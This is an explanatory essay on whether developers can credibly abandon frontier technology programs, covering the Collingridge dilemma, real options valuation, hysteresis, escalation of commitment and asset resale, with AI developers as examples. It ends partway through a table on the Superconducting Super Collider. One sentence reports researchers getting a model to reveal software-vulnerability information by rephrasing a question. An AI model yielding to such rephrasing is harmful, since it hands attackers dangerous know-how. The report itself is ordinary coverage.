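# Keeping the ability to abandon a frontier technology program

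## What it means to be able to abandon a technology program

A technology program is a long, expensive effort to develop a technology whose feasibility, value or safety is still uncertain, such as a new type of reactor, a supersonic airliner or a general-purpose AI model. A program is easy to stop in its first years, because little money has been spent, few people earn their living from it, and hardly anyone outside it would notice. But there is also little reason to stop it then, because nobody yet knows what the technology will do once it is widely used. By the time people find out, suppliers, customers and whole careers depend on the program.

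David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave this problem its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Later writers call it the dilemma of control, or the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge argued that while a technology is young, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996) recounts one of the book's examples, the car, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been simple to change the design or use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. The harms are now plain, but change is hard because other technologies have adapted to the car and would have to change with it, a condition Collingridge called entrenchment.

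Collingridge thought trying to improve forecasting was hopeless and concentrated on keeping technologies changeable. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes are found quickly and cheaply, do little damage and cost little to undo. Collingridge treated this as equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) explain that, in practice, many small units are easier to change than a few very large ones that depend on specialised infrastructure. They add that when nobody can estimate the cost of correcting a mistake, the option with low fixed costs is better because less money is lost if the choice proves wrong. Collingridge conceded that this flexibility is usually expensive.

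Croy's main criticism starts from the concession that flexibility costs money. A developer must then decide how much to buy, which depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, and Collingridge had ruled out forecasting that. For example, nobody in 1908 could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution from cars. Croy proposes a weaker rule, that some of the alternatives under development, though not all, should be easy to correct. The objection is sound when applied to how much flexibility to buy, but weaker when applied to which of two designs is more flexible. A developer can compare the fixed costs and cancellation terms of two building projects without knowing what the technology will do to the world. The developer needs a view of the future only to decide whether to pay extra for the better terms, and real options analysis, a branch of finance, is designed to estimate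 how much they are worth.

The dilemma is also stronger for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds the dilemma real but less disabling than Collingridge's starkest wording implies. Regulators did well where a new technology caused harm in familiar ways, such as emissions from combustion, and where operators built precaution into equipment and routines, as in civil aviation. They did worse with capabilities so diffuse that people disagree about what the name covers. The article includes artificial intelligence in that group.

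### Four ways to stop, and who can order them

"Stopping" covers several different acts, which leave different things behind.

| Form of stop | What stays in place | What a restart takes | Who can usually order it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | Staff, equipment and plans, ready to resume | A decision | Management, a public funder, a regulator, a legislature, or states acting together |
| Mothballing | Equipment and records under maintenance; most staff leave or move to other work | Rehiring, inspection and repair | Management, with a board willing to pay for upkeep; a legislature, for a public program |
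| Wind-down | A shrinking operation that serves out its remaining obligations | More with each month that passes | A board; the owners, if the company itself is to dissolve; a legislature, through a phase-out law |
| Exit | Nothing kept for a restart; assets go to other uses or to scrap | A new program | A company, for its own program; a legislature, for its territory; a group of states, for all of theirs |

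A wind-down is the process that leads to an exit. A pause can turn into an exit without anyone deciding to exit if it lasts long enough for the staff to find other jobs.

Some of the clearest pauses have been in research. In the 1970s a moratorium delayed early experiments with recombinant DNA, which combine genetic material from different organisms, while experts assessed the danger. Work then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. The US government later imposed a funding moratorium on studies that made lethal influenza viruses more transmissible. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the strength of control in such cases to public funding and to a small, closely connected community of researchers. A commercial program with private funding and thousands of customers lacks both of these conditions.

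The four kinds of authority differ mainly in how many programs they can end. A company can end its own program, but others can still pursue the technology. A legislature can close every program in the country, as Italy did with nuclear power. A group of states can end programs across several countries, but only to the extent that each member enforces the agreement at home.

Owners are a less obvious case, because shareholders rarely give operating orders themselves and instead choose the directors who do. In October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set out an unusual arrangement in the filing for its planned public share sale, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Under this arrangement, a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board. A separate entity belonging to the seven co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes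 on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Public shareholders will therefore be unable to force a stop or vote one down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which would give insiders the final decision.

### Permission, affordability and willingness

People often confuse three separate questions about stopping a program: whether the law permits it, whether the developer can afford it, and whether anyone with the authority to stop would do so. A developer could have a lawyer's assurance that nothing forbids a pause, and enough money to pause, but still have no one in authority who would do it.

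Permission to abandon a program depends on statutes, licences, court orders and the duties of directors. Commercial contracts matter less, because they seldom forbid a stop outright and more often require the company to pay for it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it must legally balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. This duty gives directors some legal cover for a stop that costs stockholders money, but does not oblige them to stop.

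A developer can afford to abandon a program if it can pay the exit costs, such as termination fees, severance and cleanup, and meet its other debts while income from the program falls away. This calculation excludes money it has already spent. By Mowshowitz's estimate, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in late October 2026 and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. The figures are not directly comparable, because commitments of that size fall due over years and the developer may be able to resell or renegotiate some of them. Still, a company can have a very large amount of cash and be unsure whether it could afford to exit.

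Willingness is the hardest to judge from outside, because it depends on what particular people would do under pressure. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, suggests that regulators sometimes block valuable technologies partly because they take the blame if they approve something that goes badly and get little credit if it goes well. Managers of a commercial program have nearly the opposite incentives, since they share in the gains from continuing. Willingness can also depend on what others do. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as showing that Anthropic will not slow down alone, although The Irish Times (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company called for a coordinated option to slow or pause.

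An exit is credible if the developer could carry it out, legally and financially, and outsiders have reason to believe it would do so if the stated conditions arose. Credibility depends on the kind of stop and its timing. A developer might credibly threaten to pause for a month but not to abandon the program, and one that could have left cheaply two years ago may since have signed contracts that prevent it. Whether a developer should use a credible exit is a separate question.

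Five obstacles stand in the way:

- Capital: buildings and machines made for one purpose fetch little elsewhere, so most of their cost is gone whatever the developer decides.
- Contracts: suppliers may be entitled to payment whether or not the program uses what it ordered.
- Organizational psychology: people who chose a course tend to put more into it after bad news, a pattern that researchers call escalation of commitment.
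- Staff: employees whose income and sense of purpose come from the program have reasons to defend it, and those who leave during a pause take the ability to restart with them.
- Rivals: competitors who carry on can take the customers of a developer that stops, and may recreate the danger that led it to stop.

Capital and contracts mostly affect whether stopping is affordable, psychology and staff mostly affect whether people are willing to stop, and rivals affect both. Collingridge had already described several of these pressures. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he traced them through nuclear power, the space shuttle, high-rise housing and big irrigation schemes. Genus and Stirling also point out that once everyone pictures the future in terms of one technology, competitors work on perfecting it and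 stop exploring alternatives, which leaves them all with fewer options to switch to.

### What an AI developer would be stopping

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In late 2026, the leading examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Training a model means running very large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's billions of numerical values, or weights. The company then sells access to the model by subscription or by the amount of use, usually keeping the model itself on servers that it owns or rents. This income, together with investors' money, pays for chips and researchers for the next model.

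The developer can break this loop at more than one point, with different effects. If it stops selling, revenue falls at once while rent, salaries and chip contracts continue. If it stops training but keeps selling, revenue continues for a while, and the company can use some of the idle chips to serve customers. Revenue suffers later, as rivals release better models. Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 gives some idea of how quickly that can happen. Revenue grew 45 percent in those three months. Mowshowitz considers this weak by the company's standards and connects it to a period when its models compared poorly with competitors'. Mowshowitz also mentions customers' concerns about data retention and claims of a seasonal dip, so model quality may explain only part of the weakness. Anthropic was still training new models throughout, and a company that had stopped would presumably fare worse.

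The two stops also address different dangers. A halt to training prevents the risks of a more capable successor but leaves existing models in customers' hands. A halt to sales limits misuse of an existing model, but the developer can keep training models and using them internally. Anthropic, for example, said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026. If a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the downloaded copies by halting sales.

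Governments can order either kind of stop, and in June 2026 the US government ordered one affecting sales. According to Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. Fortune (2026) traced the order to Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, whose researchers had reportedly got one of the models to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. It also suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate before its next release, for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue. An outside authority can thus impose a stop that management would not have chosen, but this does not give the developer a credible exit of its own.

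### What past cases can show

Many technology programs have been stopped. A well-documented case can prove that a stop was possible and show who ordered it, who paid and what became of the staff, but it cannot show how likely a stop is. Famous exits are famous partly because they were dramatic, and fewer historians study programs that ended quietly or continued when they should have ended. To learn how often bad news leads to a stop, one would have to start with programs that received bad news and count how many stopped and how many continued.

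One of the more deliberate attempts to collect cases is the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The researchers look for situations in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of the harm it would have done to others. They find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching related writing. They then pick a promising one and answer a fixed set of questions about it, including how much value the actor gave up and what caused them to hold back.

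By October 2023 AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three investigated cases of this kind and eleven more that were merely plausible, from chlorofluorocarbons to fracking. Jeffrey Heninger carried out the three studies, and Korzekwa summarised them:

- Geoengineering, meaning deliberate intervention to cool the climate, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion a year, yet opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most of the research.
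- Nuclear power spread widely from the 1950s, but several countries banned it or made it very expensive. By Korzekwa's account, US safety oversight raised construction costs tenfold.
- Human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, and nobody ran one until after regulators had approved several vaccines.

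Korzekwa concludes that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when enforceable regulation supports them, and that scientists have the most influence early on. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger goes further and counts such cases as long-term pauses achieved through existing institutions.

Korzekwa acknowledges some of the method's limits and warns that the write-up sounds more confident than its author is. The biggest doubt is whether the actors who held back were strongly tempted. Society might have gained trillions from faster vaccines, but it is unclear how much of that Pfizer or Moderna could have kept, and giving up a gain they could never have collected would show little restraint. By design, the sample also includes only cases where somebody held back, with no matching set in which similar worries arose and the developer pressed on. Geoengineering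 is a weak example of abandonment because it hardly got started, so there were no plants to write off and few careers to end. It shows how a technology can be stopped in Collingridge's early stage, when stopping is easy. Germany's 2011 decision to shut its nuclear plants is closer to a real exit, but it was made by the state rather than the companies running the plants.

Applying these cases to AI is harder still. A reader replying to *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that a company can train and sell an AI system within a year and might break even a few years later, so politicians would find strict rules harder to support than they did for nuclear power. Korzekwa adds that AI already has a large body of research and many people who have built careers on it, which makes it harder to establish a taboo like the one that held back geoengineering. Enforcement is also a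 problem, because a data centre training a new model may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas a half-built reactor is easy to recognise.

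## How real options analysis values the right to stop

A developer that pays extra for better cancellation terms is buying a right to stop, and real options analysis estimates what that right is worth. The method comes from the pricing of financial options, contracts that let an investor buy or sell a share at a fixed price but don't require it. A real option is a similar right over a factory, a patent or a whole program. Trigeorgis and Reuer (2017), in *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management*, stress that the holder must also be free not to act, and that regulation, competitors or earlier contracts can remove this freedom. If any of these forces a developer to keep investing, the developer has no option to abandon the program.

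Companies more often judge investments by net present value, which is expected receipts minus expected costs, with later sums counting for less because of interest. The simple form of this calculation assumes a program will run for its full life. Li, James and colleagues (2007) point out in *Real Options* that it ignores the chance to quit early and so undervalues programs that are easy to leave.

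### Stopping as a put option

A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price, called the strike price. An investor who owns a share and a put with a strike price of 80 can sell the share for 80 even if its market price falls to 30. Similarly, a developer with the right to abandon a program can give it up and take the salvage value of its assets, which is what they are worth in their best other use. The strike price is this salvage value minus any exit costs.

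Let V be what the program will be worth if it continues, S the salvage value and X the exit cost. A developer that must continue gets V, while one that may stop gets the larger of V and S − X. The right to stop is worth the average difference between these two payoffs. The formula again leaves out money already spent.

The right to stop is worth more when the future is more uncertain, because a wider range of outcomes raises the possible gains while the developer can still never end up with less than S − X. Li and colleagues add that the right loses value as assets become harder to resell or reuse.

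The analogy is loose because nobody guarantees a program's salvage value, while the seller of a financial put owes the strike price whatever happens to the share. This matters for large programs, where the bad news that makes a developer want to stop may also deter buyers of its equipment, particularly if they are in the same business.

### A program worth 180 or 40

Suppose a program will turn out to be worth either 180 or 40, with equal odds, and ignore interest. Without the right to stop, it is worth 110 on average. Now suppose the developer will learn which outcome it faces before deciding whether to continue, and can sell the assets for 70 if it stops. It will continue in the good case and have 180, and stop in the bad case and have 70 instead of 40. The average is now 125, so the right to stop adds 15.

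If a contract adds a termination fee of 25, stopping in the bad case brings in 45, only 5 more than continuing, so the right to stop is worth 2.5. If the fee is 35, stopping brings in 35, less than continuing, and the right is worth nothing.

| Terms of exit | What stopping brings in | Average value of the program | Value of the right to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No right to stop | – | 110 | – |
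| No fee | 70 | 125 | 15 |
| Fee of 25 | 45 | 112.5 | 2.5 |
| Fee of 35 | 35 | 110 | 0 |

The odds are the same in every row, but the developer becomes more committed as the fee rises. An outsider might think the developer carried on after bad news because it believed in the technology, when the fee was the reason. A fall in resale prices has the same effect as a higher fee. If the assets would fetch 70 today but only 45 after bad news, the right to stop is again worth 2.5.

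More uncertainty can restore some of the lost value. If the two outcomes are 200 and 20, the average is still 110, but the right to stop and sell for 70 now adds 25. Even with the fee of 35, it adds 7.5.

A developer can use the same arithmetic to decide what to ask for in return for accepting a fee. A fee of 25 lowers the program's value by 12.5, so the supplier should offer a discount worth at least that much. Raising the fee beyond 30 doesn't lower the value any further, because the developer would never choose to stop and pay. A developer that has already accepted a fee of 30 might therefore agree to one of 100 in exchange for a trivial discount. This effect is weaker when there are more than two possible outcomes, since the developer would still want to stop in the very worst ones.

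An easy exit also makes people more willing to start. If the program costs 120 to begin, a developer that cannot stop should reject it because it is worth only 110, but one that can stop without a fee should accept it because it is worth 125. Li and colleagues describe this as a general effect of abandonment options. The effect matters when a company argues that it should be allowed to begin because it can stop, since being able to stop may also lead it to take on riskier programs.

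### When the bad outcome harms outsiders

The developer's calculation leaves out people who have no stake in the program. Suppose outsiders also lose 60 in the bad outcome and have no legal claim against the developer. Continuing is then worth 40 − 60, or −20, to society. But a developer facing the fee of 35 still compares 40 with 35 and continues.

The fee transfers 35 from the developer to the supplier, so it does not make stopping any less valuable to society. The assets are still worth 70 to whoever buys them. The outsiders' loss of 60 is not a transfer, since nobody gains it. In the bad case, stopping is therefore better for society by 90 but worse for the developer by 5. Averaged over the good and bad cases, the fee costs the developer 15 and society 45.

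Some exit costs use up real resources. Cleaning a contaminated site takes labour and equipment that could have been used elsewhere, so it is a cost to society too, unless the developer would have had to clean up later anyway. A supplier may also lose value when a program stops, for example if its machines have no other use. That loss counts as a cost to society, even though the fee does not.

A small change in incentives would change the developer's decision. It would stop if a court could make it pay more than 5 of the 60 in harm, or if a government offered it more than 5 to stop. The supplier may also have a reason to accept a lower fee. If it would earn less than 28 by continuing to supply the program, it would be better off accepting a fee of 28, which would leave the developer with 42 for stopping. The developer may therefore be less tightly bound than the fee in the contract suggests,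 if the supplier has little to gain from the program's survival.

### Why firms stay in losing activities

In the example, the developer decides once, after receiving final news. In most programs the news keeps changing, and a developer that does not stop this year can stop next year. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, worked out when a firm should enter and leave a market under those conditions. In his model, the price of the firm's product follows a random walk, so nobody can predict the next change from earlier ones.

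Suppose the firm makes one unit a year. Let w be the yearly running cost, k the one-off cost of entering, l the one-off cost of leaving, and r the interest rate. If the price were certain to stay at its current level, the firm should enter when the price is above w + rk, which covers the running cost and the interest it could have earned on k. It should leave when the price is below w − rl. An active firm tolerates a small loss because it earns interest on the exit cost until it pays it. If the assets sell for more than the exit costs, l is negative and the firm leaves sooner.

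Uncertainty raises the entry threshold and lowers the exit threshold. Suppose a firm's price has just fallen below w − rl. Leaving now would avoid only a tiny loss, but the firm would have to pay k again to return if the price recovered. If it waits, it risks further losses but can benefit from a recovery without paying k again. The firm should therefore stay until the losses are large enough to outweigh the chance of a recovery. An idle firm has a similar reason to wait before entering, since a price that has just become attractive may fall again.

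Dixit models a firm that can pay to switch between being idle and being active. Each state therefore includes an option to move to the other, so Dixit solves for the entry and exit thresholds together. The table gives solutions for a firm with running costs of 100 a year, an entry cost of 400 and an interest rate of 2.5 percent. The price has a volatility of 10 percent a year and no trend.

| Price | Exit cost | Enter above | Leave below |
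| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certain to stay the same | 0 | 110 | 100 |
| Uncertain | 0 | 147 | 77 |
| Certain to stay the same | 100 | 110 | 97.5 |
| Uncertain | 100 | 149 | 73 |

Even with no exit cost, a well-run firm would tolerate losses of up to 23 a year before leaving, because returning would cost 400. An exit cost of 100 makes it stay longer. It also makes the firm slightly more cautious about entering, because it may later have to pay to leave.

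Dixit calls this pattern hysteresis, meaning that an effect outlasts its cause. If the price rises to 150 and then falls to 90, a firm that entered on the way up will stay in the market, although no new firm would enter at 90. Dixit found that even small sunk costs produce significant hysteresis. In *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) offers the theory as an explanation for why companies stay in business for long periods while making operating losses. Li and colleagues give the example of US imports, which responded slowly when the dollar rose in the early 1980s and even more slowly when it fell back.

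Uncertainty therefore makes the right to stop more valuable, but it also gives the owner a reason to delay using it. A developer that keeps waiting for clearer evidence, even for several years, may be acting sensibly by this standard. But the firm in Dixit's model considers only its own revenue and costs. If each year of delay also harms outsiders, the best exit price for society is higher than the one the firm would choose. Rivals also affect the decision, because one firm's move can reduce what another gains by waiting.

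### Keeping a program in mothballs

Dixit's firm is either active or out of the market. Brennan and Schwartz had already included a temporary closure option in *Evaluating Natural Resource Investments* (1985), which models a mine that the owner can open, close temporarily or abandon as the price of the metal changes. Dixit and Pindyck developed the idea in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), using oil tankers as one example. A tanker's owner pays once to lay up the ship, pays for upkeep every year, and pays again to bring it back into service.

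Mothballing a ship is worthwhile only if upkeep costs less than operating at a loss and restarting costs less than beginning again. With running costs of 100 and upkeep of 20, the owner loses less by mothballing once revenue falls below 80, ignoring switching costs. Switching costs and uncertainty lower that threshold. If revenue falls much further, the chance of a recovery no longer justifies the upkeep, and the owner should scrap the ship.

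A cheap way to pause tends to make final exits rarer, because an owner who can wait for 20 a year has less reason to give up for good. Pausing is useful when the owner needs time to gather more information. It is less useful when the evidence already justifies ending the program, since mothballing keeps a restart possible. If restarting is very expensive, for instance because a specialised team has dispersed, mothballing offers little, and the owner must again choose between running at a loss and leaving.

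### Steps that a developer cannot undo

The value of being able to stop is closely related to the value of avoiding irreversible steps, which environmental economists studied before the term "real option" existed. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when its future value to people is unknown. They found that a decision-maker who compares only average outcomes will tend to take an irreversible step too soon if better information is on its way. Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Quasi-option value is the amount that the expected information adds to the value of keeping the choice open. It exists even for someone who does not mind risk.

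Suppose an irreversible step would bring in 10 this year and then, with equal odds, either a further 50 or a loss of 40 next year. Taking it now is worth 15 on average. Waiting gives up the 10, but if the developer will know by next year which outcome to expect, it can take the step only if the outcome will be good, and waiting is worth 25 on average. Waiting is therefore better, even though acting now would be profitable. Without the new information, waiting would be worth only 5, so the quasi-option value is 20.

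If the developer can undo the step next year, it should instead act at once, collect the 10 and reverse course in the bad case, for an average of 35. If nobody learns anything until somebody takes the step, waiting is worth only 5, and the developer should go ahead, preferably with a small trial that it can reverse. Li and colleagues report a similar distinction in Pindyck's work on projects such as nuclear plants. Uncertainty about how hard a plant will be to finish is a reason to start, because only building resolves it, while uncertainty about material prices or future regulation is a reason to wait, because these become known whether or not anyone builds.

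Economists who apply this reasoning to AI have reached different conclusions, depending on how they think people will learn about the harms. Acemoglu and Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), model a technology that raises productivity but may prove dangerous, and find that society should adopt it gradually while learning about the risk. Gans, in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), argues that if people discover harms mainly through use, faster adoption can reveal them sooner. This argument is stronger when adoption is reversible. Both papers are theoretical, so neither can be used to predict how quickly people will learn about a particular danger.

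Some of a company's steps are also harder to reverse than others. Publishing a model's weights is permanent, and a contract with a large termination fee is hard to reverse. In the earlier example, a developer that agrees to the termination fee of 35 before the news arrives gives up a right worth 15. It would lose nothing if it could sign on the same terms after the news.

### Whether organizations use the option

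These calculations all assume that an organization with the right to stop will use it when stopping is worth more than continuing. Adner and Levinthal argued in *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004) that this is often untrue of open-ended programs. An investor holding a financial option cannot make the underlying share more attractive, but a program manager can change the program. The manager also receives ambiguous news about the program instead of a share price that is visible at any time, and usually has no deadline equivalent to the option's fixed expiry date.

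Their central claim is that nobody can prove a program has failed. A missed milestone shows only that the team did not succeed with the time and money it had. If one group of customers rejects a product, another may want it. Failed attempts also suggest new things to try, including some nobody had considered when the program began. A team can therefore keep redefining success, and each new goal gives it a reason to continue.

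Adner and Levinthal also distinguish between "holding the option" and "being the option". An executive with twenty projects holds the option on each and can close one without much consequence. The manager who runs that project, and so is the option, may damage their career by closing it and may know little about better uses for the money. At one technology firm, staff used "death row" for projects that the company had formally agreed to end but kept reprieving.

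If they are right, real options analysis can make matters worse by justifying programs that depend on a stop that never comes. In the earlier example, a developer paid 120 to start a program worth 110, because the right to stop raised its value to 125. If its managers would stop only half the time after bad news, the program is worth 117.5 and the developer should not have started. To break even, the developer needs at least a two-in-three chance that they will stop after bad news.

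Their remedy is to limit in advance what a project may become. The organization specifies the technical approach and the market, sets milestones and a deadline, and closes the project if it misses them. They accept that this will waste some discoveries. They also doubt that a whole firm can bind itself this way, because it may later have good reasons to break its own rule, so they expect the discipline to work mainly on lower-level units.

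McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow replied in the same issue of the journal with *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*. They object that abandonment is only one kind of flexibility. A company can also shrink a project, delay it, or turn it to another use, and these choices have value even if the company never abandons a project. They also argue that criteria fixed at the start reflect only what people knew then, so a team that learns something important halfway through should be free to revise them.

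McGrath and colleagues blame management for programs that run on too long. They say failures such as the Iridium satellite network and London's Millennium Dome happened largely because nobody applied options reasoning with discipline. In their view, deciding in advance what will count as failure is only one of many ways to make stopping easier. Others include announcing a spending limit, replacing the project's champion, making costs visible, and having people who did not start the project evaluate it. They cite a study of the troubled baggage system at Denver's airport, which found that only one part of the process of pulling back involved comparing the investment with earlier expectations.

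McGrath and colleagues also describe a company that wanted to sell services based on Bluetooth, a short-range wireless technology. Its team had planned a large, irreversible investment, assuming that millions of people would soon own suitable devices. In 2001 McGrath encouraged the team to proceed in stages, starting with small markets where customers would pay to solve an existing problem. The company later moved the project into another business and closed the separate venture, which McGrath and colleagues say was easier because sunk costs were lower. The case illustrates the method well, but it is a single small venture that McGrath advised, and it provides little evidence about programs that have already spent billions.

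The reply is persuasive for commercial projects, where a failed drug that turns out to treat another disease is a success. It is weaker when the stop is meant to prevent harm. A developer that has promised to halt when its technology becomes dangerous does not keep that promise by finding another use for the technology. It is also not enough to blame every failure on poor management. Management may well be at fault, but a board still has to estimate how its actual managers will behave before it counts on them to stop.

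A third article in that issue, *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004), argues that the danger lies mainly outside unregulated for-profit organizations and that firms need freedom over timing when returns are volatile. That freedom fits Dixit's model, in which a firm benefits from waiting, but it also gives a manager who is reluctant to stop a respectable excuse for delay.

### Evidence from experiments and companies

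There is some experimental evidence that thinking about options helps people stop. Gnutek's *Behavioral biases in capital budgeting* describes an experiment in which Denison (2009) asked some participants to evaluate an investment using net present value and others to use real options explicitly. The options group was less prone to escalation of commitment and more likely to abandon an unprofitable project. Denison attributes this to the method repeatedly reminding people that they could stop, which makes them more likely to think of stopping when things go wrong.

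Gnutek repeated the design with 48 students and former students in Gothenburg, and added a third group that used the payback period, the time a project takes to earn back its cost. Participants played a controller at Ericsson judging a new hard drive for mobile phones. The project looked profitable until a competitor launched a better product. Continuing was then worth about $42 million, and selling the project about $55 million. Participants rated how strongly they would recommend continuing, from 1 to 10.

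| Method | Participants in the analysis | Average recommendation to continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real options | 13 | 2.1 |
| Payback period | 17 | 3.6 |
| Net present value | 16 | 4.7 |

The gap between the real options and net present value groups was statistically significant, even though both had the same information about the sale price. The gap between the real options and payback groups was not, but with so few participants the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The payback group also had an advantage, because Gnutek told them that Ericsson had on average accepted projects that paid back within three years. When the payback period rose to five years, they had a simple figure to compare it with. They got five years by counting money already spent, which is a mistake under the theory, but it pushed them towards the right decision. A simple threshold may therefore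 achieve some of what options training does, although this experiment cannot separate the effect of the threshold from that of the payback method.

Students who evaluate an imaginary hard drive have no income or reputation at stake. *Equity Stakes and Exit* reports another laboratory experiment, in which some participants were closer to the position of an owner because they received a failing venture's cash flows and controlled the decision to leave. They discounted bad news, stayed too optimistic and left late, while participants without those incentives left at nearly the best time. The article suggests automated decision rules and an end to equity-based pay as possible remedies. Guha (2009), in *Two Essays on Escalation of Commitment*, found that managers made more mistakes in using put options than call options, which are rights to buy, and traced the difference to a feeling of ownership.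 The right to abandon a program is a put, so it may be one of the options that managers handle worst.

Late exit is not always a mistake, and Dixit's model makes it hard to tell when it is. Li and colleagues describe experiments by Bragger and others in which people managed a simulated product. Those who received more variable feedback took longer to quit and invested more often, as did those who could not buy information. Real options theory predicts that people wait longer when results are noisy. But escalation researchers have also found that people persist more after ambiguous feedback, so the results fit both explanations.

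Data from companies raise the same difficulty. O'Brien and Folta (2009), in *Sunk costs, uncertainty and market exit*, found that uncertainty makes firms less likely to leave an industry when the sunk costs are substantial. Dixit's model predicts this, since a firm that could return cheaply would have little reason to delay leaving. But managers attached to what they have already spent might behave in much the same way. Reuer and Leiblein (2000), cited by McGrath and colleagues, found that companies investing abroad did not limit their losses in the way options theory suggests they would. A later review, *25 Years of Real Option Empirical Research in Management*, lists which biases affect the use of real options as an open question.

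## Capital that cannot be recovered

Firms with large sunk costs are slow to leave an industry, and part of the reason is financial rather than emotional. Money already spent should not in itself affect the decision to leave, but it has usually bought something, such as half a building, that reduces the cost of finishing and leaves the developer with some assets to sell.

### The cost to finish

Suppose a program costs 100 in total and will be worth 80 when finished, so it isn't worth starting. A developer started it anyway, having expected it to be worth more. The developer can sell whatever it has built for 30 percent of what it paid, and there are no exit costs.

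| Already spent | Still to pay | Gain from finishing | Gain from stopping and selling | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | −20 | 0 | Do not start |
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 6 | Stop |
| 40 | 60 | 20 | 12 | Finish |
| 80 | 20 | 60 | 24 | Finish |

Once the developer has spent about 29, finishing leaves it better off than stopping. If it has spent 40, for example, finishing leaves it 20 worse off than if it had never started, while stopping leaves it 28 worse off. The threshold depends on the resale price of the assets. If they would sell for 60 percent of their cost, the developer should be willing to stop at any point before it has spent 50. If they would sell for nothing, it should finish once it has spent 20.

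The same arithmetic applies when a program turns out to be dangerous. After the developer has spent 40, finishing is worth 8 more than selling, so an expected harm to outsiders of more than 8 would justify stopping. After it has spent 80, the harm would have to exceed 36. The same evidence of danger may therefore justify stopping a program early but not late, even for a decision-maker who counts outsiders' losses in full and disregards past spending.

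The argument assumes that each sum spent reduces the remaining cost by the same amount, which is often untrue of large programs. If the developer learns after spending 40 that the rest will cost 90 instead of 60, finishing would lose 10, while selling would still bring in 12. A developer can spend heavily for years without getting closer to the point where finishing makes sense. The argument also gives a program's backers a reason to understate its cost at the start and spend quickly, so that finishing looks cheap by the time the true cost is known.

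### What assets fetch when a program stops

The resale price depends mainly on asset specificity, the degree to which an asset loses value outside its original use. The best broad measurements are in Kermani and Ma's *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*, which uses American bankruptcy filings from 2000 to 2018. A company reorganising under Chapter 11 bankruptcy keeps operating but must report what its assets would fetch if it closed and sold them over six months to a year. Specialist appraisers usually inspect the assets to make these estimates. Kermani and Ma divided each estimate by the asset's net book value, which is its original cost minus depreciation.

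In the average industry, fixed assets such as plants and machines would sell for 35 percent of their book value. The figure ranged from over 60 percent in transport services to under 10 percent in personal services. Inventory would sell for 44 percent on average. Book value already excludes depreciation, so the loss compared with the original price is larger. A typical machine that cost 100 and has depreciated by half would sell for about 17.

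The filings contain estimates rather than sale prices, and they come from companies in trouble. However, the estimates roughly match auction prices for aerospace and construction equipment, and lenders who value industrial equipment at healthy firms assume a recovery of about 30 percent. Kermani and Ma found that recovery is lower when assets are expensive to move, custom-designed or quick to wear out, and that these three features account for nearly 40 percent of the variation in recovery between industries. As Dixit's theory would predict, firms with less resaleable assets sell fewer of them and cut investment more when the future is uncertain.

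Prices also depend on who else is selling. Kermani and Ma found only a modest effect in ordinary times, with recovery rising 1.5 percentage points when an industry's sales growth is 10 points higher. The effect can be larger in a crisis. *Does industry-wide distress affect defaulted firms?* found that creditors of a failed company recover less when its whole industry is in distress and the surviving firms are short of cash, especially if only that industry can use the assets.

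### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was a particle accelerator that the US government began building around Waxahachie, Texas. It would have sent protons in opposite directions around a 54-mile ring and collided them at far higher energies than any existing machine could reach. Physicists had already given up one accelerator to get it. In the early 1980s, Isabelle, a collider under construction at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, had problems with its magnets. Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994) reports that President Reagan's science adviser offered to support a far more expensive machine if the government's panel of physicists recommended cancelling Isabelle. The panel accepted unanimously.

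| Year | Estimated total cost | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1982 | $2–3 billion | Physicists discussed the machine at a summer study |
| 1987 | $4.4 billion | Reagan approved it |
| 1989 | $5.9 billion | A senior Energy Department official said the department would build it for that price or not at all |
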